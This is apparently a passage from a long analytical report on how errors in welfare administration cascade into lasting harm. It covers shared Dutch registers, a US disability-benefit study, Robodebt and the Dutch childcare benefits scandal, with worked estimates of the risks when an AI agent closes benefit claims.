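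Saskia's case was extreme, but the weakness behind it was general. In 2014, the Netherlands had eleven such shared registers in use or planned, including those for addresses, vehicles and incomes. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Seen from the perspective of citizens, anti-fraud measures and governance* (2014) found that errors were usually difficult to correct and that corrections could not always apply retroactively. DutchNews.nl's *Minor government errors have a major impact* (2014) reported that a wrong address could spread to the tax office, the student loan service and the water boards, and that some people lost benefits and got into serious financial difficulty.

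The auditors recommended a central desk for errors that had spread. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Data management the system of basic registers for citizens and businesses* (2019) reported that five years later there still wasn't one. A national reporting point opened in January 2021 for people who cannot get an error fixed or don't know whom to contact, according to RvIG's *Errors in Government Records hotline launched* (2021). That October, the Kafkabrigade told the Senate that there was still no overview of where data went and no procedure for correcting it between organisations. It concluded that officials could not judge whether a change was proportionate because they could not see its consequences. An AI agent working in the same office would not be able to see them either.

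### What happens to people who lose support

The deadline route is harder to study because people who lose benefits often differ from those who keep them. Simply comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of the loss from the effect of whatever led to it. Researchers therefore look for cases in which something close to chance decided who lost support.

In the United States in 1996, date of birth determined whether many young people on disability benefits had their eligibility reassessed. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) pays cash to disabled people on low incomes, including the families of disabled children. A new law required the Social Security Administration to reassess these children under stricter adult rules when they turned 18. The agency reviewed nearly 90 percent of those who turned 18 just after 22 August 1996, and almost none of those who had turned 18 before. *Does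 Welfare Prevent Crime?*, by Deshpande and Mueller-Smith, compares young people whose 18th birthdays fell on either side of that date, using benefit records linked to two decades of court and prison records.

Those with the later birthdays averaged 2.21 criminal charges between the ages of 18 and 38, compared with 2.04 for the others. That gap understates the effect of losing SSI, because the later birthday raised the share who lost it by only 36 percentage points. Dividing the gap of 0.17 by 0.36 gives nearly half an extra charge for each person removed. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith put the increase at 20 percent. The chance of being in prison at some point in a given year rose from 4.7 to 7.6 percent. They found no such jump when they repeated the test with 22 August in other years.

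The charges suggest that many people were trying to replace the money. Charges for theft, burglary, fraud, prostitution and other offences that bring in income rose by 60 percent, while all other charges rose by 10 percent.

The harm also lasted longer than the difference in benefits. In the first five years, removal at 18 lowered the chance of receiving SSI by 45 percentage points. By 2007–2012 the difference had shrunk to 14 points, yet the effect on income-related charges had grown from 3.6 to 5.7 points. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith infer that losing income in early adulthood did lasting damage, and that the recession of those years probably added to it. But the difference shrank mostly because people in the comparison group lost their SSI too, so the study can't show what would have happened if the agency had restored the benefit after a month or a year.

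The effects on work were more favourable. Removal raised the share of young people earning at least $15,000 a year, roughly a full-time minimum wage, from 10 to 14 percent. Average earnings rose from $4,200 to $5,000, but this replaced only a small part of the nearly $10,000 a year lost in benefits. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith also cite randomised studies from the 1970s in which welfare payments to released prisoners increased reoffending, probably by discouraging work. Most of the more recent studies suggest that financial support reduces crime. One found more crime among refugees in Denmark who received lower benefits, and another found that one-off cash help reduced violent crime.

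Much of the cost fell on people who had nothing to do with the decision. For each person removed, the government saved $46,100 on SSI and Medicaid and gained $3,000 in tax over two decades. The later costs, which would not appear in the benefit file, were $41,000 in additional government spending on police, courts and prison, and an estimated $85,600 to victims.

These figures do not carry over directly to a wrongful housing-benefit closure, because the SSI removals were lawful, affected people at a vulnerable age, and lasted far longer than one missed payment. They do show how the copying and deadline routes can combine. In most states, people on SSI get Medicaid automatically or almost automatically, so someone who loses the cash may also lose the means to pay for treatment. A 2020 study by Jácome, which Deshpande and Mueller-Smith cite, found that losing Medicaid raised the likelihood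 of prison for low-income men, particularly those with a history of mental illness.

A second natural experiment began in 2007, when Indiana hired IBM to run its welfare services and replaced local caseworkers with online forms and call centres. The new system tolerated fewer paperwork errors, and callers faced long waits. It had reached two-thirds of the counties when the state halted it in 2009. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) uses records of nearly 3 million recipients to compare changes in enrolment between those counties and the rest. Enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel before the rollout.

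One year after the rollout, enrolment was 15 percent lower in food assistance, 24 percent lower in cash aid for families with children, and 4 percent lower in Medicaid. The declines differed mostly because claims were harder to renew in some programmes than in others. The neediest people were more likely to drop out at renewal, while the burdens of a first application mostly deterred less needy people. Some economists would count the effect on first applications in the system's favour.

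Four years after the state reversed its decision and dropped the system, Medicaid enrolment was still 2 percent lower in the counties that had used it. Wu and Meyer did not measure what happened to people who dropped out, so their results show how long a loss of cover can last but not how much illness or debt it caused.

### Estimating a cascade link by link

Before closing a claim, an agent could estimate the cascade by listing everyone who reads the record or depends on the payment. Each entry is a link in a chain of effects. For each link, the agent would record what has to happen first, how likely the link is to follow, how long it would take, and whether anyone could reverse it. Multiplying the probabilities along a chain gives the chance of reaching its end, and adding the delays to the closing date gives the date of that final effect. The agent would then look for the earliest date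 on which something irreversible could happen.

Suppose the agent ends the housing-benefit claim on 20 March because of a data match that turns out to be wrong. The claimant also gets cheap prescriptions, which the health department gives to anyone on housing benefit. The department copies the list of open claims on 31 March, and the claimant's next prescription is due on 8 April. All the numbers in the table are invented.

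| Link | What has to happen first | Chance once it has | Date | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant doesn't get the $600 | The agent closes the claim | 1.00 | 1 April | Yes, the office can pay late |
| The rent is short | The $600 is missing | 0.70 | 3 April | Mostly, for a late fee |
| The landlord files for eviction | The rent is short | 0.20 | 17 April | No, the court filing stays public |
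| The claimant goes without medicine | The agent closes the claim | 0.10 | 8 April | No |

If nobody corrects the closure, the chance of an eviction filing is 1.00 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The chance of missed medicine is 0.10, which already accounts for claimants who pay full price. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.86 × 0.90), or about 23 percent. They probably aren't, because someone without savings is more likely to face both. In that case, fewer households would suffer irreversible harm than the 23 percent estimate implies, but more would suffer both harms.

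The earliest irreversible event falls on 8 April, but the simplest way to prevent it is available only until 30 March. If a caseworker reopens the claim by then, the health department copies the right status and the payment goes out as usual. If the caseworker reopens it on 2 April and pays the same day, the rent is safe, but the health department still lists the claim as closed, so someone has to contact the department before 8 April. A correction on 10 April is two days too late for the medicine but can still prevent the eviction filing.

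The same list can be used to compare options. A suspension leads to the same missed payment on 1 April, but the prescription is safe if the health department counts suspended claims as open. Giving notice with an end date of 20 April makes every date in the table about a month later.

These dates are more reliable than the probabilities. If the landlord's chance of filing were 0.05 instead of 0.20, the chance of an eviction case would fall from 14 to 3.5 percent, and at 0.50 it would rise to 35 percent. The agent has little basis for choosing among these figures. But the payment date, the rent date and the day of the health department's copy are fixed, and the office could give them to the agent.

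### Where the estimate goes wrong

An agent cannot include a link it doesn't know about. The housing office may not know that the health department uses its list, just as Dutch officials had no overview of where their data went. Leaving out a link gives it a probability of zero, so an estimate from an incomplete list of links will tend to be too low. An unknown reader may also act before the first irreversible date on that list.

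Even if the agent knew everyone who reads a record, it would still have to guess how each of them responds to a change. One bank may close an account as soon as the death file lists its owner, while another may telephone first. The inspector general's audit counts wrong death entries but not how many of them led to a closed account, so it can't be used to estimate how likely that outcome is, even though this cascade is well documented.

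Averages also hide the people who are worst affected. In the SSI study, some young people found steady work after losing the benefit and others built up several criminal charges, but hardly anyone did both, so the average increase of half a charge describes neither group. The annual chance of prison rose by half for men and more than tripled for women, though women started from a much lower level.

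The 20 percent chance that a landlord files for eviction could also be an average of two very different groups. Suppose that one in ten of the tenants who can't pay their full rent was already behind, and that landlords file against these tenants 80 percent of the time. For the other nine, the chance is only about 13 percent. The average is still 20 percent, but an agent that uses it for a tenant already in arrears will estimate the risk at a quarter of its true level. The agent could find out which group a claimant belongs to by checking the claim file for a letter about arrears.

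The estimate also treats each file as independent, although many errors have a common cause. Suppose the agent closes 1,000 claims after data matches, and each match has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong. About 200 closures would be wrongful, and the number would rarely be below 175 or above 225. But if the matches go wrong because a large employer reported two months' wages as one, many errors occur at once. The agent can also be the common cause. If its instructions lead it to read back pay as a regular wage, it is likely to make that mistake in many files.

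Errors that arrive together also take longer to fix. If caseworkers can reopen ten claims a day, they need four working weeks to reopen 200 that were wrongly closed. If they started on 20 March, they would reach the last claimants around 17 April, when the first landlords go to court. The estimate for each file might have been based on a caseworker being free within days.

Something similar happened in Indiana, where callers overwhelmed the new call centres. Wu and Meyer recount that Texas hired Accenture in 2005 to computerise decisions about children's health insurance, then cancelled the contract in 2007 after the system wrongly ended thousands of cases in a two-county trial. In the US death records, 1,859 of the 10,431 wrong reports corrected in 2016 came from a single pilot project to collect records of very old deaths.

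Large batches do not always bring a surge in recorded errors. Kornfield, Rein and Natanson (2025) reported that officials planned to move millions of names to the death file, and that current and former staff expected more living people to end up in it by mistake. The agency found 12,504 errors in 2025, slightly more than the 7,000 to 12,000 a year that the Social Security Advisory Board had described in 2019, but a smaller share of the deaths posted. The count includes only mistakes that the agency has already recognised.

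### Trying a change on a copy first

Computer security has a similar problem but a better approach to it. When attackers get into a company's network, a defender may want to disconnect a machine or lock an account, but either step can cut off people who have done nothing wrong. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that first tries such a countermeasure on a simulated copy of the network. The simulation is meant to reveal cascades, such as those that follow when the disconnected machine is the only one that translates web addresses for everyone else. The system also prepares a script to undo each proposed action, and a person has to approve anything irreversible.

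The design is sensible, but its benefits are unproven. Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured how quickly their system loads data and raises alerts, how accurately it detects attacks, and how long it takes to produce a recommendation. They report no test of whether the simulated copy predicts the damage a countermeasure would do. The component they trained can only choose one of four ways to look for evidence or give a final verdict, so the detection results don't show whether disconnecting a machine is safe.

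A defender can copy a network because its machines log their connections to one another and the company usually owns most of them. A housing office could likewise copy its database, close the claim in the copy and run the software forward to 1 April. The test would show the missing $600 and, if the office had recorded the arrangement, the wrong status in the health department's list. It would not show whether the claimant has savings or how patient the landlord is. To find that out, the agent would have to ask the claimant before closing the claim.

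## Robodebt: how averaged income became debts, and what could be repaid

Asking the claimant only helps if the office knows what to do when the claimant doesn't reply. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government wrote to people before raising a debt against them, but if they did not reply, it assumed that its own estimate of their income was right. It pursued hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients in this way between 2015 and 2019, and putting it right has already taken longer than the scheme lasted. Unlike the later unlawful cancellations of jobseeker payments, Robodebt mostly reclaimed past payments, but the government also took deductions from benefits that people were still living on.

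### From a year's earnings to a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments under the name Centrelink. Employers reported to the tax office, and could give one total for a whole financial year, which runs from July to June. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme described the procedure in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023):

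1. Software compared the employer's total with what the recipient had reported.
2. If the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the employer's dates.
4. Wherever this averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the department recorded an overpayment and demanded the money back, with a possible penalty of 10 percent.

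Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses the job, and lives on benefits from January to June. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 in that fortnight. The claimant correctly reports no earnings from January onwards. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software spreads it over 26 fortnights.

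| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight, January to June | A$500 | A$75 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$425 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

With the penalty, the department demands A$6,077.50 from someone who owes nothing. If the employer had given the real dates of the job, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over only July to December, and no debt would have appeared. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were exposed to the same mistake because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

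Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for a compliance officer to check. The officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply details of each payment. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff time as possible.

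The scheme shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who had to show that they had not been overpaid during periods up to five years back. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some letters went to addresses people had left years before. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

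Claimants who replied could fare as badly as those who did not. The claimant in the example might log on and confirm the annual figure of A$26,000 because it is correct, without being warned that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

### What followed a notice

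If the recipient was still on benefits, Human Services deducted the debt from their payments. Former recipients had to agree to a repayment plan. If they did not respond, the department could take their tax refund or pass the debt to a collection company, which earned commission on what it recovered. Many people first heard of their debt from a collector. According to Information Age's report on the Royal Commission's findings, some people took out loans, used credit cards or drew down their retirement savings to pay.

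In 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, although she had agreed to a payment plan. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), her daughter was unwell at the time and the family could no longer afford her medical care. This is another example of the deadline route, because a refund would return the money long after the child needed treatment.

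The Royal Commission also considered several deaths by suicide. Rhys Cauzzo, 28, died in January 2017, about ten weeks after a collection company began to pursue him for A$17,000. The New Daily (2023) reported that the company sent six letters and telephoned 13 times over the debt, which the government later reduced to zero. Jarrad Madgwick, 22, died in 2019 after learning of a debt of just under A$2,000 while he was trying to get unemployment benefit. According to Riotact, his mother told the inquiry he had believed that he would not be paid because of the debt.

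The Royal Commission was cautious about the cause of these deaths. It described the two men as caught up in the scheme, and wrote that a third death "appears to have resulted" from a letter about a discrepancy. It was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", but gave no total. Services Australia, which had replaced Human Services, could not supply figures, and the Royal Commission accepted that it was difficult to see how anyone could gather them reliably. It held the scheme responsible for harm to the families of people who took their own lives because of the despair the scheme caused. The BBC's *Robodebt* used firmer wording, reporting a finding of at least three known suicides as a result of the policy.

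Human Services had known since September 2015 that Cauzzo suffered from anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, so it did not need a forecast to know that he was at risk. The Royal Commission concluded that his file should have carried a vulnerability indicator, according to a government summary of its report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. People with a current indicator could get a review with a staff member. Nobody can say whether that would have changed what happened to him.

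### The warnings

Human Services ran the payments, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind them. Both had reasons to doubt the scheme before it began. In 2014 Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with those staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent differed. Averaging therefore rarely gave the right amount, though the comparison doesn't show how large the errors were or who gained from them.

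| Date | What officials learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Human Services went on developing the scheme |
| February 2015 | A briefing told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the law would have to change | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed |
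| Mid-2015 | About 60 percent of the people in two pilots did not respond | A manager decided not to send the draft briefing on the results to the head of the department |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Human Services did not appeal, but went on averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Social Services never had it finalised |
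| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence | The government stopped relying on averaging alone eight weeks later |

The best chance to end the scheme came in early 2017. The press was reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had opened an inquiry. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then provided the advice along with a false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials used that report to defend the scheme for the next two years.

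The Royal Commission put its referrals of individuals in a chapter that was sealed until 2026. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services while the two departments prepared the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The NACC did not refer anyone to prosecutors because the admissions it had obtained were not admissible in a criminal trial.

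Human Services' ability to undo single debts also helped the scheme survive. When a recipient won at the tribunal, the department gathered other evidence for that one case and did not change the method. In early 2019 a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish it. The department used other evidence to recalculate her debt to nil, hoping this would end the case, rather than argue the point and get a ruling.

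### Cancelling the debts

A second challenge, by Deanna Amato, succeeded in November 2019, when the government settled and agreed to a court declaration that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Shortly before, on 19 November, the minister had announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. Recipients began a class action the same day.

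The Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of that case, and in May 2020 the government promised to refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and to reduce unpaid ones to zero. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission*, an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It settled the class action that November, and group members received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022.

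The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account. The lawyers for the class appealed, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved this on 23 June 2026. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each.

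Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first payments after individual assessment in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated October 2026). A dispute over the payout continues. In August, the class action's funder went to the appeals court over it (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Recipients do not have to declare the compensation as income, but those on income support must report changes in their bank balance, which could affect their benefit.

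Counts of the people affected range from 125,000 to 526,000 because they measure different things. Information Age counts 526,000 people who received debt notices. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people. The 381,000 figure covers people who had paid something and got it back, while 125,000 people registered for the new settlement in time. The two largest figures probably differ mainly because some people's debts did not rely on averaging. In the scheme's last years, only 52 to 66 percent of debts involved averaging.

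The Royal Commission gives A$746 million in refunds and A$1.751 billion in debts written off. These amounts probably overlap, because A$1.751 billion is close to the total of all the unlawful debts, including those that people had already paid. Adding the A$112 million from 2022 and the A$548.5 million cost of the new settlement, including legal and administrative fees, to the A$1.751 billion gives A$2.41 billion. This is consistent with the "more than $2.4 billion" that SBS News reports as the total cost.

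### What could be restored

Human Services began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. The table counts from that month, for someone who received one of the first of these letters.

| Harm | What the person has received | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A false debt on the record | Restored: the government cancelled it | At least 3 years and 8 months |
| Money paid towards a false debt | Restored: a refund of the sum | At least 3 years and 8 months |
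| Distress, months of disputes, the cost of borrowing to pay | Redress only: a share of A$112 million, then of A$475 million | About 6 years for the first share, and 10 to 12 for the second |
| Medical care that a family had to go without | Money at most, too late to buy the care when it mattered | Beyond repair |
| The death of a son | An apology, and possibly money | Beyond repair |

Even the remedies in the first two rows restored only the record and the sum. A person who emptied a retirement account in 2017 and got the money back in 2020 had lost three years of returns on it. The refund also did not undo the accusation. Many recipients told the Royal Commission that being treated as debtors had severe and lasting effects on them, and some lost all faith in government.

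Cancelling the debts came first and took one policy decision, because the department had records of what each person had paid. Compensation takes far longer because someone has to find out what happened to each claimant afterwards, and Centrelink's files don't contain that information. The administrators of the new settlement can spend up to A$60 million on this work.

### Would a better estimate of the harm have stopped it?

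A careful estimate of what false debts would do to people probably would not have stopped Robodebt on its own. The scheme was unlawful because averaging could not prove a debt, and this would have been just as true if every debt had been easy to reverse. Senior officials had the legal advice and the 95 percent figure, and some of them hid what they knew. They would most likely have shelved the estimate along with the law firm's draft. The case is therefore weak evidence that agencies do harm because they fail to foresee it.

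Robodebt is much better evidence on when harm becomes hard to repair. A false debt that exists only in the department's own records can be deleted with no lasting effect. Once a letter has gone out, the recipient has been frightened and has had to deal with paperwork. The serious losses began when the department took money or sent in a collector, and it could have waited at several points before that.

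One such point came when a recipient did not reply. The department could have asked the employer, as its officers used to do. Checking all 866,857 discrepancies at the old rate of 20,000 files a year would have taken 43 years, which explains why nobody wanted to do it. But the Royal Commission thought the files officers had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money worth recovering. Leaving the rest alone would have cost less than it seemed. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.772 billion. It saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

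Another chance to intervene came between raising a debt and collecting it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that staff not begin or continue recovery while someone is disputing a debt, unless a law expressly allows it. This would have protected people who objected but not those who never received the letter, so a safer rule would also delay recovery until somebody had confirmed the income for each fortnight.

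The third was Human Services' pause in January 2017. The department used the time to improve the letters and the website, then resumed the scheme with income averaging still in place, and Jarrad Madgwick learned of his debt more than two years later.

Human involvement was not enough to prevent false debts. In the department's manual programme of 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on averaged income when nobody replied. In 2017 the minister added a manual step before each averaged debt, but the false debts continued. Earlier compliance officers had caught errors because they obtained the payslips. Having an AI agent pass a case to a caseworker helps little if the caseworker sees only the same averaged figure of A$1,000 a fortnight.

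Some recipients really had been overpaid, and waiting would have delayed recovery of that money. It is unclear how many there were, because although the department reported that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt, most of those debts came from averaging. The delay would have mattered little in any case, because at the end of 2016 Parliament removed the six-year time limit on recovering such debts. The department could have spent another year checking a real overpayment and still have collected it.

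## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: what the repair has shown

The Dutch government has found its benefits scandal much harder to put right than Robodebt, where Australia could cancel the debts with one policy decision. For years the Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefit and demanded earlier payments back. The affair became public in 2018, the government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, and it resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Almost six years later, about 16,000 parents are still waiting for a decision on part of their compensation, while thousands of others have probably received money by mistake.

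### How a small error became a large debt

Dutch parents who work or study can claim childcare benefit, which covers part of their childcare bill. The tax office paid it monthly in advance, based on an estimate, and settled the account after the year ended. Parents had to pay the rest of the bill themselves and be able to prove that they had.

The chain began with a risk-scoring model that, from 2013, ranked applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Staff examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that staff who received a high-scoring file got no explanation of the score, so they did not know what to look for.

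Officials also picked out whole groups without the model. In the case that eventually exposed the scandal, an anti-fraud team suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven, and in 2014 the tax office stopped the benefit of families who used it. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families, whose payments the tax office had stopped before asking for evidence.

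The tax office also treated entitlement as all or nothing, which hurt parents who could not prove every payment. Suppose a year's childcare costs €15,000 and the benefit covers 80 percent, or €12,000. The parent should pay the other €3,000 but can prove paying only €2,700. The table compares the tax office's approach with a proportional one.

| | All or nothing | In proportion to proven costs |
|---|---|---|
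| Costs the parent can prove | €14,700 | €14,700 |
| Benefit for the year | €0 | €11,760 |
| Amount to repay | €12,000 | €240 |
| Monthly instalment over two years | €500 | €10 |

The Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the law allowed a proportional calculation. It later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

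The tax office could also label a parent as having caused the overpayment intentionally or through gross negligence. The label could prevent the parent from getting a personal repayment plan or an out-of-court debt settlement, according to the Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026). In the example, a parent who could spare only €100 a month would then have had no way to reduce the €500 instalment.

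Software made only part of the first of these decisions. It scored applications, but officials chose nationality as an indicator, stopped the payments and assigned the label, and judges approved the recovery of a whole year's benefit. An AI agent in the officials' place would also have demanded the €12,000 if it had been instructed to apply the law as the courts then interpreted it.

### From one benefit to the whole household

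A court case brought by one family's children shows how such debts grew. Their mother received childcare benefit for eleven years. The tax office reclaimed large sums for 2007 and for every year from 2011 to 2017, deducting part of the money from her housing, healthcare and income-related child benefits, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the office recovered or withheld more than €200,000 in total, and that she lost the family home twice because of the debts.

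Her housing benefit shrank, although nobody had questioned her right to it, because the same office ran both benefits and could deduct a debt on one from payments of the other. The copying route therefore needed no outside organisation here. It led to the deadline route, because the lost housing benefit left her short of money when the rent or mortgage was due. The court described a snowball effect, in which the tax office deducted old recoveries from new benefits until the family was in severe financial need.

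Losing the benefit could also make the original decision look correct. A parent who cannot pay for childcare may have to give up work, and a parent without work is usually no longer entitled to childcare benefit. A caseworker reviewing the file six months later would see a parent with no job and no valid claim. An agent that checked only the current facts would uphold the decision to stop the benefit, even though that decision had caused the parent to give up work.

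Some couples divorced under the strain, and some parents lost custody of their children, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

### Children in care

In 2021 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, found that the authorities had placed 1,115 children of recognised victims in care between 2015 and 2020. The count later passed 2,000 as the government recognised more victims and the statisticians added later years. These figures do not measure how many of the children would have stayed at home if the tax office had left their parents alone, because families with money troubles are more likely to come to the attention of child protection in any case.

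In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar families that the scandal had not touched, and found no indication that being affected had raised the chance of a child protection measure. This is evidence against the claim that the scandal caused most of the placements. But a comparison of averages cannot rule out that debt was the deciding factor for particular families, and the statisticians had no record of the courts' reasons for each decision.

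Another reason for caution emerged only in 2026: many of the recognised victims may not have been victims, and including them would have diluted the comparison. Suppose that being affected raised the chance of a placement from 3 to 5 percent, but that 45 percent of the families in the affected group had not been harmed in this way. The group's average would be 4.1 percent, and a true difference of 2 percentage points would look like 1.1, which is easy to miss when placements are rare.

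The government has since accepted some responsibility but has not settled the statistical question. Its September 2026 letter to parliament, published by 1848.nl as *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), discusses young people who had gone through one state intervention after another, starting with the wrongful recoveries. According to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), the government had promised to have all the placement files reassessed but is not doing so for now.

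The broadcaster interviewed one family that had got its children back. Nora, 12, and her sister Zoë, 13, had been living with a foster family, and Nora had been home for two months. A court can reverse a placement, but the parents have still missed years of their children's lives. The longer a placement lasts, the more a return also means taking a child away from people she has come to know.

### Six years of repair

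When the government decided to compensate victims, it expected several thousand. Around 70,000 parents applied, and 44,000 people received compensation. In December 2020 the government settled on a flat payment of €30,000 for each recognised victim, with more for those who had lost more. Flat payments to 44,000 people would come to €1.32 billion, before extra damages, debt relief or staff costs.

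By early 2026 the ministry had completed almost all of the full assessments and the applications for help with debts, according to the letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Most of the remaining work is compensation for additional damage, such as a lost home or career. As with Robodebt, the office's files do not record these later losses, so someone has to reconstruct them.

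The ministry has tried to avoid calculating each loss exactly. In January 2025, a commission led by Van Dam advised offering two routes, both using the same generous fixed amounts for each kind of damage, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2026). On one route, parents tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which uses the story to work out the sum. On the other, MijnHerstel, parents enter their damage online themselves.

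Four in five parents choose SGH, the slower route. Parents who use MijnHerstel can start at once and expect an offer after a month, while SGH takes three times as long once it begins, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The wait to start SGH is 180 days, according to Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Neither source explains the preference, but people whom an office once accused of fraud may reasonably prefer talking to someone who will hear them out to filling in another government form.

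The ministry wants everyone entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. SGH completes about 300 applications a month and would need to complete at least 675 a month to meet that deadline, or roughly 10,000 over the remaining 15 months. At its present rate, those 10,000 would take almost three years, until the middle of 2029. The cabinet has also proposed keeping wider support for victims available until at least 2030, according to Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*.

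Judges have stopped trying to set a realistic deadline for decisions. On 2 December 2026 the Council of State ruled on cases brought by parents who had not received a decision. Roughly 16,000 parents were waiting, and in mid-August the benefits agency, which has taken over this work from the tax office, was processing 2,770 of their applications. The agency could not say how long an application usually takes. The court therefore applied the two-week legal deadline, which it knows is unrealistic, and set the penalty for missing it at zero until June 2027 (Raad van State, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen*, 2026). It described the situation as one with only losers, and reasoned that a penalty would not speed up decisions and would now do more harm than good.

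Even a prompt and generous payment may restore less than it seems to. The mother who lost her home twice got nearly €200,000 back from the tax office, but had to spend all of it on her debts.

### Mistakes in both directions

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated had not been victims. Its evidence came from seven people closely involved in the assessments and from internal emails and memos. At €30,000 each, the payments to those 20,000 people total at least €600 million.

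Most of the dispute concerns the "stop letter". The government counted parents as victims if the tax office had stopped their benefit without sending one, because they had then had no chance to show that they were entitled to it. Officials warned from the beginning that records showed the tax office had sent the letter to many of these parents. According to NL Times' account of the NRC investigation, successive state secretaries knew of the records but kept the assessors from using them. They assumed, without examining the records, that these were incomplete or irrelevant, or that using them did not suit a scheme meant to make amends. Earlier in 2026 the Government Audit Service confirmed that the records existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

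The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but replied that nobody could reach a well-founded conclusion about the number "without reassessing all individual files". It added that the letter records were widely assumed to be incomplete when the repair began, so the government had chosen to believe parents.

The ministry is right that 20,000 is an estimate by insiders, not a count of files. A letter in the records also proves only that the tax office sent it. As in the Robodebt scheme, some letters may have gone to old addresses, and a parent who received one may still have lost a benefit unfairly. But the audit removed the original reason for ignoring the records, and the estimate is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. In one extreme case, a court found that a family that had received almost €700,000 had, with hindsight, not been a victim at all, according to Welingelichte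 Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026).

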